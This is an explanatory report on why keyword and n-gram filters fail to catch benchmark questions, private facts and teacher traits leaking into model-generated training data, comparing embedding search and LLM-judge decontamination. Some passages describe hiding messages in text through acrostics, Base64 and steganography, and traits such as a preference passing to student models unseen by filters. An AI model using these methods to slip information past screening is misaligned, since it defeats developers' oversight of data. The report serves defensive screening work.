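# Why Keyword Filters Miss Leaked Information in Model-Generated Training Data

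## What can leak into generated data, and what a string filter can see

Language models now write much of the text that developers use to train other language models. Developers call this text synthetic or model-generated data. The model that writes it is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The same model can be both. A row is a single training example, usually a prompt with a response.

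Developers generate training data partly because growing models need trillions of words and the supply of human writing is limited, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a project for which the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text. Developers can also end up with model-generated data by using existing datasets. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Amazon trained on nine million rows from 17 public datasets. The team generated no responses of its own, but several of the datasets already contained text by DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and other models.

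*MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how a teacher model, an open Qwen model, wrote training rows for a cybersecurity model. The team started with 219,661 source documents, including vulnerability records and official guidance, which came to about 65 million tokens. They put these documents into the teacher's prompt and asked for paraphrases, textbook chapters, blog posts, short questions with answers, and explanations of severity scores. Other prompts produced conversations between an invented user and an expert. The same Qwen model then graded every row, and the team dropped those that scored below 8 out of 10. This produced about 936 million tokens for one training stage alone, roughly fourteen times the length of the source.

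Anything in the source documents, the teacher's prompt or the teacher's own memory can end up in the rows, including protected content, which is whatever the developer wants to keep out. This is often a benchmark's questions and answers, because a student trained on them scores well without having the ability being tested. Test material in training data is usually called contamination. Protected content can also be private facts, such as the names in a company's personnel conversations, or information from after a cutoff date, which the student must not have read if the developer wants to test its forecasting. It can also be a behavioural trait of the teacher, such as a political slant or a readiness to deceive. Leakage means that protected content reaches the dataset in any form from which a student or a reader can recover it.

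In the literature, "semantic leakage" usually means that words in a prompt influence a model's output without good reason. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues introduced the term in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). Given the opening "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". They found the effect in all 13 models they tested. This differs from the leakage this report covers, because the liking for yellow was not secret and the effect is a bias in how models write, whether or not anyone trains on the output.

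### How a lexical filter works

A lexical filter accepts or rejects a row by its characters or words. It first normalises the text by converting it to lower case, collapsing runs of spaces and line breaks, and stripping punctuation, so that trivial differences do not hide a match. Characters that look alike can still have different codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. A standard conversion named NFKC turns full-width letters, ligatures and non-breaking spaces into their plain equivalents, but it does not turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a" or remove zero-width characters. A thorough filter therefore also needs a table of look-alikes and a rule that deletes invisible characters. The filter must also cover the whole row. Ovadia and colleagues join all text fields and all turns of a conversation into one string before searching it.

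The simplest search is for keywords, such as names, code words or the title of a benchmark. A regular expression can match all strings that share a format. Public vulnerability identifiers, for example, consist of "CVE", a hyphen, a year, another hyphen and at least four digits. Such a pattern has to run before the step that strips hyphens. Many keyword lists use word stems, so that one entry covers several inflected forms. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the party game Taboo, applied stem bans while the model was writing. The bans covered inflected and derived forms, but they occasionally blocked suitable words that shared a root with a forbidden one.

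Exact matching looks for an entire protected item, such as a full test question. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which presents a model for industrial procurement, removed exact copies of its benchmark's items from the material it used for rewriting and for generating questions. A copy with a sentence missing would get past this check, so most teams add n-gram matching.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so a text of L words contains L − n + 1 of them. The filter stores every n-gram in the protected items, then checks each candidate row for a match. Ovadia and colleagues set n to 13, which gave about 467,000 distinct n-grams from their 27,201 pieces of benchmark text. They removed any row with at least one match. Their whole procedure removed about 3.78 percent of the candidate rows.

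Other teams want more evidence before they drop a row. Chang and colleagues took about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and dropped a row only if it contained at least half of some item's phrases. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses runs of five tokens and measures the fraction of the test item that the matching runs cover. The length of the run matters as much as the rule for dropping a row. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (Udandarao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) allowed runs of 6 to 13 tokens, where earlier work had used 13, and accepted more false matches in order to miss fewer leaks. One false match linked an encyclopedia entry on the American pilot James Doolittle to a quiz question about the German government that Hitler destroyed, because both contain the words "in the 1920s and early 1930s".

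In an invented example, the protected content is one test question: "A train leaves Lyon at noon and covers 465 kilometres to Paris at 155 kilometres per hour. At what time does it arrive?" The filter lower-cases the text, strips punctuation, and rejects any row that shares six consecutive words with the question.

| Row | Is it a leak? | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| "Exercise 7: a TRAIN leaves Lyon at noon, and covers 465 kilometres to Paris at 155 kilometres per hour. At what time does it arrive? Three o'clock." | Yes | Rejects it; after normalising, the whole question matches |
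| "The rail distance from Lyon to Paris is 465 km. An express sets off at 12:00 and averages 155 km/h. When does it pull in? At 3 p.m." | Yes | Accepts it; the longest shared run is two words |
| "Travellers' English, lesson 3. To ask about a bus, say: At what time does it arrive?" | No | Rejects it; the stock question is exactly six words long |

A filter with a seven-word window would let the phrasebook through and still catch the copy. No usable window would catch the reworded problem, because it shares at most two words in a row with the original ("to Paris", "does it"), and a filter that rejected every text with a shared pair would reject nearly all English prose.

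Much less rewording than that is enough to get past the filter. Changing one word breaks every n-word window that includes it, so changing every nth word breaks them all. In a 60-word problem, four such substitutions defeat a 13-gram filter, and seven defeat an 8-gram filter. A question of fewer than n words has no n-grams, so the filter cannot match it.

### Four kinds of leak

Some leaks are easier for a reader to recognise than others. The easiest to recognise are those that restate the protected content in other words, like the reworded train problem. Translating a text, changing its notation or renaming a story's characters has the same effect. All of the protected content is still there, and a reader comparing the two texts would recognise it. Benchmark questions often leak in this way.

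A string filter has more trouble with facts that the text implies, or states more exactly than its writer could have known. For example, a row supposedly written in January 2016 might predict that 51.9 percent of British voters will choose to leave the European Union. The words are ordinary, and plenty of people made predictions that month, but the exact figure reveals the leak because it is the actual result from June. A filter that banned "51.9" would also remove every harmless row containing that number. To catch the leak, a checker needs to know what the supposed writer could have known, and the row doesn't contain that information.

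Text can contain an encoded message that only a reader with the key can recover. The first letters of successive sentences may spell a name, or a password may appear in Base64, a common way of writing data in letters and digits. A filter can list the Base64 forms of a known password, but not its form under every code that two parties might agree on. The better methods of steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text, also leave no visible sign of the message.

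The most distant kind of leak is a statistical pattern that no single row contains. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes how a teacher model with a favourite colour leaves traces of that preference in number sequences unrelated to colour, and how a student model trained on those sequences often becomes more likely to name the same colour. A string filter has nothing to match, because a teacher with a different preference might also have written any one of the sequences.

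### When a list can be complete

All four kinds get past the filter for the same reason. A lexical filter's verdict depends only on a row's normalised text, so rows with the same meaning can get different verdicts if they are worded differently. The filter therefore flags every leak only when somebody can list every harmful form in advance, individually or by pattern.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a related result about guards, which are programs that block or pass a model's output. If a model can produce every finite string, a guard that makes no errors in either direction exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for any string whether the policy forbids it. A ban on a list of phrasings is decidable because a simple automaton can enforce it correctly by reading the text once, one step per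 character. A ban on all false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, as is a ban on programs according to what they do when they run, so every guard for these policies gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings.

Amer and colleagues point out that an exact guard always exists in principle for outputs of bounded length. Dataset rows have a maximum length, so the theorem does not prove that screening a dataset must fail. It also sets no lower bound on a guard's average error. A keyword filter has a more ordinary weakness, which is that its list is only a proxy for the protected content. The filter enforces the list perfectly, but the proof of exactness covers only the list.

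For some protected content, matching a string works as well as recognizing the content itself. A password or an access key is useful only if every character is right, so there is only one form to search for, apart from encodings. Verbatim copies are just as easy to find, and identifiers are nearly as easy. Ovadia and colleagues used identifiers to remove vulnerability records that appeared in parts of their benchmarks, looking them up by number, and code records whose commit hashes (the fingerprints of particular software changes) overlapped with a test set. They did this before the teacher saw the documents, which is the right time, because a teacher that retells a record may drop the number but keep the substance.

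A generating model breaks the assumption behind the list because it is used to reword text. The MiST project's paraphrasing prompt asked for different vocabulary and sentence structure while keeping the technical meaning. These are nearly ideal conditions for leaked content to pass a 13-gram filter. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may miss paraphrased or equivalent test content, and say that removing records at the source partly compensates for this.

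Forbidding a word does not help much either, because a model can convey the same meaning in other words. When *Don't Say It!* banned certain word stems, the model used synonyms and circumlocutions. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the secret word, so a keyword filter would have passed every one. But when the secret was "violin", one model described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". A reader, usually the same model, was then given a secret and asked which of two stories belonged to it. For five of the seven models, the reader was right 64 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A stricter instruction to avoid all associations mostly backfired. The stories strayed so far from the secret that the reader's accuracy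 for Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 25 percent, so reversing each answer would have made it right 75 percent of the time.

Naming the exact secret word is harder than choosing between two stories. The guesser succeeded in 45 of 210 trials when given up to 20 attempts. Short jokes leaked nothing, largely because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. The risk of leakage is greatest when the teacher is free to choose its subject and imagery, as in stories.

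One can also build the list from the teacher's actual mistakes. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) had five models summarise personnel dialogues without revealing private data. They collected the summaries that did reveal it and asked another model to write short, readable Python filters for the recurring patterns, such as "approved by" followed by a name. The filters caught 95.3 percent of the bad summaries from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 55.6 percent of those from Gemma3-12B. On average, they caught 83.4 percent when applied to the model whose errors they were based on and 68.1 percent when applied to a different one, so a list that works well on one teacher needs retesting when the teacher changes.

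(Readers who compare these papers should watch the word "sound". For Amer and colleagues a sound guard blocks everything forbidden. For Kim and colleagues a sound filter never rejects anything valid, and a filter that catches everything bad is "complete".)

### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of real leaks that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean rows that it flags. In the train example, recall is 50 percent and the false positive rate is 100 percent, because the filter rejected the only clean row along with the copy.

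Recall is harder to measure, because its denominator includes leaks that nobody has found. A second detector helps by finding some of them. Chang and colleagues screened mathematics and knowledge benchmarks with an exhaustive 8-gram search, which found 26 contaminated pairs of training row and test problem. They then compared embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and found 42 more by checking the closest pairs by hand. The n-gram search therefore found 26 of 68 known pairs, a recall of at most 38 percent, since any pair that both methods missed would lower the figure. Most of the 68 were verbatim or lightly reformatted problems, so many of the misses probably involved no serious paraphrase.

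The same project shows that when leaks are rare, most of a filter's matches can be false even if it seldom flags clean text. In the sampled 8-gram screen, 11,874 candidate matches with the programming benchmark SWE-bench came from standard testing code, which the team judged harmless and kept. That is only about 0.13 percent of the nine million rows, but more than three times the 3,529 rows that the screen removed for all ten of its benchmarks together.

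A low count of flagged rows does not measure recall. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a 10-gram audit of web text that models had rephrased. In the worst configuration, the audit flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents, or 0.057 percent, and the study calls the contamination negligible. The audit supports the claim that long verbatim overlaps with the benchmarks are rare. It does not show that reworded test questions are rare, because rephrasing would have hidden them from a 10-gram search. *IndustryLLM* concludes more carefully from its own n-gram screen that string-level filtering cannot fully eliminate paraphrased overlap. Partly for that reason, it treats its benchmark as a development tool and not as a strictly blind test.

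So far, recall and false positive rate have counted rows. A row-level detector is used to decide whether to keep each row. A dataset-level detector is used to decide whether the dataset as a whole contains something it should not, so its errors are counted in datasets. A filter that is accurate on rows can still be inaccurate on datasets. If a filter flags one clean row in 10,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean dataset of 10,000 rows is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. A rule that rejects a dataset on any single flag would therefore reject most clean datasets of that size.

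The opposite failure is worse, because every row can pass while the dataset still carries a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. The rows went through a keyword filter and an LLM judge that scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, but student models trained on them still developed a stronger preference for dolphins. The researchers also ran a crude dataset-level check, still a lexical one, that compared word counts with those of a neutral teacher's paraphrases. "Wave" looked suspicious at first, with five occurrences against one, but that is a tiny difference in 10,000 rows, and each use made sense in context. Even a better dataset-level test that detected the trait might not identify which rows the developer should delete.

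## Finding the same content in other words

Benchmark contamination is the best-measured case of leakage through rewording because the protected content is a published list of questions. Researchers can reword a question, plant it in the training data, check whether a detector finds it, and measure how much the student model's benchmark score rises.

### What an n-gram window misses

The usual n-gram length is 13, which OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers disclosed about screening the training data of nine models. The n-gram length ranged from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, and was 13 for four of the nine. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared 50-character strings instead. Every method the developers named was lexical, though Google mentioned a semantic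 check for Gemini 2.5 without saying how it worked.

A shorter window misses fewer edited copies but matches more text that isn't a copy, and multiple-choice tests are especially prone to these false matches. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives two algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. One is about groups whose order is the square of a prime and the other is about groups of order 42, but both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". With the option letters, that makes twelve identical words in a row. A 10-gram filter wrongly flags the pair, while a 13-gram filter avoids the mistake by one word, unless both rows continue with the word "Answer". Searching for the question without its options removes this source of error, though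 a short question may then have too few words to form an n-gram.

The same paper shows how little a rewording has to change. GSM-8K, a benchmark of grade-school math, has a problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three of them, but the numbers and the answer, $18, stay the same. The longest runs of words the two versions share are "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", at four words each.

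| What the filter requires | Does it catch the reworded duck problem? |
|---|---|
| 13, 10 or 8 words in a row | No |
| 50 characters in a row | No; the longest shared string has 25, counting spaces |
| 6 words in a row | No, unless punctuation marks count as words, which makes "at the farmers' market?" six units long |
| 5 words in a row | No, unless the filter reduces words to stems, so that "bakes muffins" matches "bake muffins" |
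| 4 words in a row | Yes, along with every harmless row that contains "at the farmers' market" |

The original problem has 52 words and therefore 40 overlapping runs of 13 words, none of which appear in the reworded version. Some benchmark authors put a canary, a unique marker string, in their files, but a reworded question no longer includes it.

### How far reworded tests can raise a score

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model gains anything from training on reworded test questions. They had a strong model such as GPT-4 reword each benchmark item, ran a contamination check on the new version, and asked for another if the check found a match. They also reformatted large numbers and swapped abbreviations for full terms, because long numbers and technical names can cause matches by themselves. Then they trained Meta's Llama 2 models on the reworded benchmarks and tested them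 on the originals.

Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent on MMLU and from 28.7 to 95.3 percent on GSM-8K. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, the related CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0 to 81.1 percent, above the 67.0 percent the paper reports for GPT-4. When the researchers reworded the MMLU questions but left the answer options unchanged, Llama 2 13B reached 89.9 percent.

These models are now old and small, and their exposure to the reworded test was extreme, with sixteen passes over it in the case of MMLU. The experiment gives an idea of how far a score can rise, but a few stray rows in a large corpus would probably raise it much less. Models can also forget leaked items during later training. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that this can happen even with test items repeated 144 times, if the training data exceeds five times the "Chinchilla" amount,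 a standard estimate of how much data suits a model of a given size. This is more reassuring about leaks early in training than about generated rows that developers use in the last stages, when little training follows.

Yang and colleagues also searched existing datasets. CodeAlpaca, a set of about 20,000 coding instructions and answers written by GPT-3.5, contained reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, or 12.8 percent. One of them asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. GPT-3.5 may have memorized the benchmark task or produced a common exercise, and we can't tell which from the row. Datasets written by people can have the same problem. The training set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, contained rewordings of 79 of the 5,000 test problems. One test problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem asks how many are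 divisible by 11.

### Searching by meaning

An embedding search can find pairs that share no long run of words. One can treat a text's embedding, which is a list of numbers, as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. The screener embeds every row and every test item once, computes the cosines, and flags each pair whose cosine is above a chosen threshold. This is feasible for large datasets. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 gigabytes of text in two days on eight H100 chips.

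Choosing the threshold is harder, because two texts can have a high cosine similarity when they share only a subject, not the same content. Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold worked across MMLU. At 0.8, the search could pick out reworded algebra questions but had trouble finding reworded sociology questions. At 0.4, it would flag many unrelated algebra questions, because algebra questions resemble one another. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model. On HumanEval, they used 0.9 with one model and 0.6 with another.

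A screener can calibrate the threshold by labelling a sample of pairs at each level of similarity. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to label 128,408 pairs of programming tasks. Below a cosine of about 0.35, fewer than 1 percent of the pairs had the same content. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60 to 85 percent above 0.8. They suggest a practical threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, but even above 0.8, a search by cosine alone would discard many rows that don't contain the leaked content. These results also apply to only one embedding model and one kind of text, so a screener with different data needs to repeat the calibration.

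*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) shows how many false alarms an uncalibrated search can raise on real datasets. Before training a cybersecurity model, the Cisco team screened public fine-tuning data with exact matching, an 8-gram check, an embedding search and an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether two texts match. In the Tülu 3 collection, exact matching found none of the GSM-8K questions and the 8-gram check found 0.15 percent. The embedding search flagged 82.99 percent, even with its threshold raised to 0.8 to reduce false alarms. The judge confirmed matches for 4.4 percent of the questions. For HumanEval, both string checks found nothing, the embedding search flagged all 164 tasks, and the judge confirmed 46.3 percent. The judge's figures may be somewhat low because the report describes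 judging only a subset of the matches.

The Cisco team could check its own tools on Open-Platypus, a dataset whose creators had disclosed that it contains MATH problems. Exact matching found 97.80 percent of the benchmark in the dataset, but the 8-gram check, which required more than half of an item's tokens to match, found only 42.78 percent. A screener who knows of such a dataset can run every detector on it first and find a weak one with little effort.

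Their design also leaves a small gap, because the embedding search ignored pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 on the assumption that exact matching would catch them. A short question with one word changed could score above 0.95, be missed by exact matching, and have too few intact 8-grams for the remaining check. A screener should let the ranges of neighbouring tests overlap.

### Retrieving neighbours and asking a judge

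The embedding search is good at finding possible rewordings but poor at confirming them, so Yang and colleagues used it only for the first step of their LLM decontaminator. For each test item, the program retrieves the k most similar training rows. It then asks a strong model, in their case GPT-4, whether each retrieved row is a rewording of the item. With k set to 1, as in their search, checking CodeAlpaca against HumanEval takes 164 judgements, whereas comparing every row with every task would take about 3.3 million.

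The table gives each detector's F1 score on sets of 200 pairs, half of them rewordings and half random. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are real leaks. Random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover three MMLU subjects, which are algebra, sociology and US history.

| Detector | MMLU, reworded in English | MMLU, translated into Chinese | HumanEval, reworded in Python | HumanEval, translated into C |
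|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General embedding model | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 | 0.938 | 0.774 |
| Multilingual embedding model | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 | not tested | not tested |
| CodeLlama embeddings | not tested | not tested | 0.903 | 0.438 |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

The zeros in the first row exaggerate the weakness of n-gram filters. The procedure for writing the rewordings discarded any that a contamination check could catch, so the rest were bound to get past a similar filter. Ordinary paraphrases, which aren't written to evade a filter, sometimes leave a long run of the original text intact that an n-gram filter could catch.

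The high scores in the last row come from ready-made pairs that the researchers supplied, so they are weak evidence about the retrieval step. If the embedding search fails to retrieve a leak, the judge never gets to assess it. Random pairs are also easy to reject, whereas a real search returns the nearest neighbours, which are the hardest clean rows in the dataset. Half the pairs were leaks, a far higher proportion than in any real dataset.

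The number of neighbours retrieved can make a large difference. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for the content of competitive programming problems from the site CodeForces, the nearest row matched in content for 28.4 percent of the problems. Looking at the nearest 100 rows in each training dataset raised the figure to 75.9 percent. For MBPP, a benchmark of entry-level Python exercises, the nearest row matched for about 90 percent. A search that retrieves only the nearest row may therefore be adequate for simple exercises but miss most leaks of harder problems.

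Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against their own hand labels for 190 pairs. It recognised at least 96 percent of the pairs in which both texts posed the same task. When the training row posed a broader task that included the test item, the judge missed 30.4 percent of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5 percent for MBPP. It wrongly flagged up to 5.5 percent of the pairs that did not match.

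That last figure matters when the judge checks many neighbours of each test item. On MBPP, it wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of unrelated pairs. At that rate, if its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one of 100 unrelated rows for 99 percent of the test items. For this reason, the researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck the flagged pairs.

A smaller model can do part of the work with less compute. The same team trained two open models on the judge's labels. The MBPP model had a recall of 89.3 percent and a false positive rate of 0.7 percent, and the CodeForces model had a recall of 83.6 percent and a false positive rate of 0.8 percent. These rates measure agreement with the judge, so they do not count errors the models learned from it.

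### Translation between languages

A translated question shares almost no strings with the original, but a student model can still learn the answer from it. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on a Chinese version of the MMLU test, and its score on the English version rose from 54.8 to 80.9 percent. An n-gram filter can't catch this kind of leak. Neither can an embedding model trained on only one language, because the model gives a sentence and its translation quite different embeddings.

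A multilingual embedding model solves most of this problem, but not reliably. The model in the table found nearly all the Chinese translations of history questions, with an F1 of 0.985, but its F1 was only 0.111 on English rewordings of history questions. The paper does not explain the failure. Anyone using such a model should test it on known pairs from every language and subject in the dataset.

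Programs can be translated between languages in the same way. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0 to 48.2 percent on HumanEval's Python tasks after training on C versions of them, and to 67.1 percent after training on versions in five languages. The embeddings did worse on C than on reworded Python, while GPT-4 as a judge did almost as well on both. Within one language, renaming variables, reordering operations or adding dead code (instructions that never run) can also hide a program from string matching.

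Spiesberger and colleagues found accidental translations in ordinary training data. One row has a Chinese comment asking the reader to sort a dictionary by value, which is also an MBPP task. Another has a C function for the volume of a sphere that returns the wrong result because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. The judge still counted it as a match because its instructions were to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions. That rule is sensible for measuring exposure to a benchmark, but a screener worried about leaked answers might want to record whether the answer is present and correct.

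Tools made for comparing programs did not help much. A pipeline that looks for cloned code removed 0.21 percent of the MBPP matches the team confirmed, and a code embedding model with a threshold of 0.8 removed 0.20 percent.

### How common the problem is in a real corpus

Most developers keep their training data private, so the best evidence comes from Olmo 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of its fine-tuning data and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates of test items. They count a training row as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve the row is enough to solve the test item. They found at least one duplicate for 76 percent of the CodeForces test problems and for every MBPP problem.

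About 40 percent of the closest MBPP candidates were duplicates, many more than the judge's false alarms alone could produce at an error rate of 4.5 percent.

The team then ran published screening methods on the confirmed pairs. The 13-gram rule from GPT-3 removed 6.09 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.10 percent of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.87 and 0.57 percent. Recall was therefore very low, but much of the shortfall comes from the broad definition of a match. In 63.2 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9 percent of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two texts described different problems that the same algorithm solves. Only about 27 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 30 percent of the MBPP pairs were restatements, paraphrases or translations. The Olmo team had also screened its data beforehand, which may have removed some of the easier matches.

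The search also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic test in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage. The developers used this test, a set of logic puzzles, to report the model's performance, and have since corrected the mistake. A string filter should catch such copies if someone runs it on every dataset against every benchmark the developer intends to report.

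To measure the effect of semantic duplicates, the researchers split a benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries written from logical outlines, they generated the duplicates by writing new stories from the same or slightly altered outlines. Accuracy rose from 66.0 percent to between 86 and 88 percent on both halves, and the model did just as well on mysteries with no duplicate in its training data as on those with one.

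Results differed on the other benchmarks. On MBPP, semantic duplicates of half the questions raised accuracy from 46.4 to 55.1 percent on that half and to 53.6 percent on the held-out half. Exact copies raised accuracy on the copied questions further, to 63.0 percent, but barely helped with the rest. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles made little difference, and puzzles with shuffled clues, new categories and new wording lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

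The team also ran the test with fewer duplicates. From the MBPP results, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training rows duplicate any given test item. To match that rate, they took 10,000 fine-tuning rows and replaced 500 with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. After ten passes, they tested the models on the other 125 mysteries. Models trained with the duplicates outscored those trained on clean rows by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of Olmo 3's lead arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4 percent after the fifth pass to 51.0 percent after the tenth.

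Calling this dose "realistic" is generous, because the rate comes from a benchmark of very common exercises, whereas the corpus contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. Duplicating 125 items at once also meant that 5 percent of the training rows came from one benchmark. The estimated rate is uncertain too, since an appendix mentions only tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP task in a collection of roughly 350 million texts. If that count covers the whole collection and not just the pairs that the judge examined, the natural rate is more than a thousand times lower than estimated.

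Even so, if duplicates of some test questions raise the score on others, a developer who discovers leaked questions after training can't correct the score by dropping them, because the score on the rest is still too high. Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026) add in *When Benchmarks Leak* that removing items changes the test and becomes unreliable once contamination is more than slight. In MBPP, it would remove the whole test, because every problem has a duplicate.

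Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second, related benchmark alongside the main one. A gain on only the main benchmark suggests that the student has learned the test. The model must do clearly better than chance on the second benchmark for the comparison to be useful. For MuSR, they used TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles that was too hard for Olmo 3, which scored 28 percent when guessing would give about 24. The flat score on TrueDetective is therefore only weak evidence that the student learned nothing general.

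### Looking beyond paraphrase

Some generated rows resemble a benchmark without restating any of its questions. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a four-level test for synthetic data, in which each level is meant to catch less obvious resemblance than the one before.

The first level averages the log-probabilities that a trained model assigns to the least expected fifth of the tokens in a test question. An unusually high average suggests that the model has seen the question before. The second level flags only rows that have a high cosine similarity to a benchmark item, fall into a cluster near the benchmark's embeddings, and differ statistically from ordinary training text. The third level compares the steps of written reasoning. The fourth compares the model's accuracy on the original benchmark with its accuracy on five paraphrased versions. A significant drop on the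 paraphrases counts as a sign of memorisation.

Mehta tested this on 450 items from MMLU, GSM-8K and HumanEval, with four kinds of planted leak. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Planted leak | 13-gram overlap | Embedding similarity | LLM decontaminator | Mehta's four-level test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact questions | 0.925 | 0.520 | 0.780 | 0.960 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4 | 0.400 | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.875 |
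| Related problems, not paraphrased | 0.165 | 0.490 | 0.550 | 0.755 |
| Reasoning in the benchmark's style | 0.210 | not given | not given | 0.650 |

The 13-gram filter's F1 of 0.400 on paraphrases qualifies the zeros in the earlier comparison. It implies a recall of at least 25 percent, so an n-gram filter catches some paraphrases when nobody has selected them to evade it. The decontaminator's score of 0.810 is also well below its scores in the test by Yang and colleagues.

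The extra levels help least where the leak is clearest. Their gain over the decontaminator is 6.5 points for paraphrases and 20.5 points for related problems. For related problems, the abstract gives an average improvement of 26.5 percent over existing methods, but that figure leaves out the decontaminator. The results come from controlled leaks, and Mehta acknowledges that real ones may look different and that the thresholds remain hard to choose.

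Two of the levels are of limited use for screening a dataset before training, because they need a model that has already trained on it. The fourth can also miss paraphrased leaks, which matter most here. A student that has learned from paraphrases should also do well on new ones, which would shrink the drop in accuracy that the test measures.

### When a similar problem is a fair training example

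Mehta's third kind of leak consists of similar types of maths problem and related programming tasks. A good textbook also contains these, so a filter that removes ever more distant resemblances eventually starts removing material the student is supposed to learn.

Yang and colleagues found an example of this difficulty in GSM-8K. In a test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The problem asks for the sum of the father's and brother's current ages. A problem in the official training set has the same structure, but Diane is 16 and the condition applies when she turns 30. The test answer is 50 and the training answer is 47. A student that had memorised only the training answer would therefore get the test problem wrong, but one that had memorised the steps would get it right even if it could not solve any other form of age problem.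 Yang and colleagues left open whether such a pair counts as contamination.

Under the functional definition it does, since learning to solve Diane's problem is enough to solve Emil's. This definition tracks what inflates a score, but it is very broad. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. One of its duplicates in the Olmo 3 data is to find the largest sum of any contiguous part of a list, and the answer is a well-known algorithm. Programming courses teach that algorithm because it solves many problems. A developer probably could not remove every such row and still have a dataset that teaches programming. The finding that all MBPP problems have duplicates partly reflects how elementary the problems are.

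Some evidence supports the distinction between duplicates and merely similar rows. Training on the closest rows that were not duplicates raised the MBPP score by only 2.4 points, within the margin of error, while semantic duplicates raised it by 7 to 9. The same comparison on MuSR is less informative, because the closest rows in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. The MuSR duplicates also came from the benchmark's own story generator. None of the students trained on fresh mysteries from that generator, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of duplicating particular test items from that of practising the genre.

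The MBPP results also make it less clear that such gains are hollow. Training on MBPP's semantic duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval, a related benchmark, from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. The students may have become better at programming, or the two benchmarks may share so many basic exercises that duplicates of one are duplicates of the other. Spiesberger and colleagues also acknowledge the more basic objection that a developer may want every common task in the training data. A model that has practised a task is useful for that task, even if its score is poor evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

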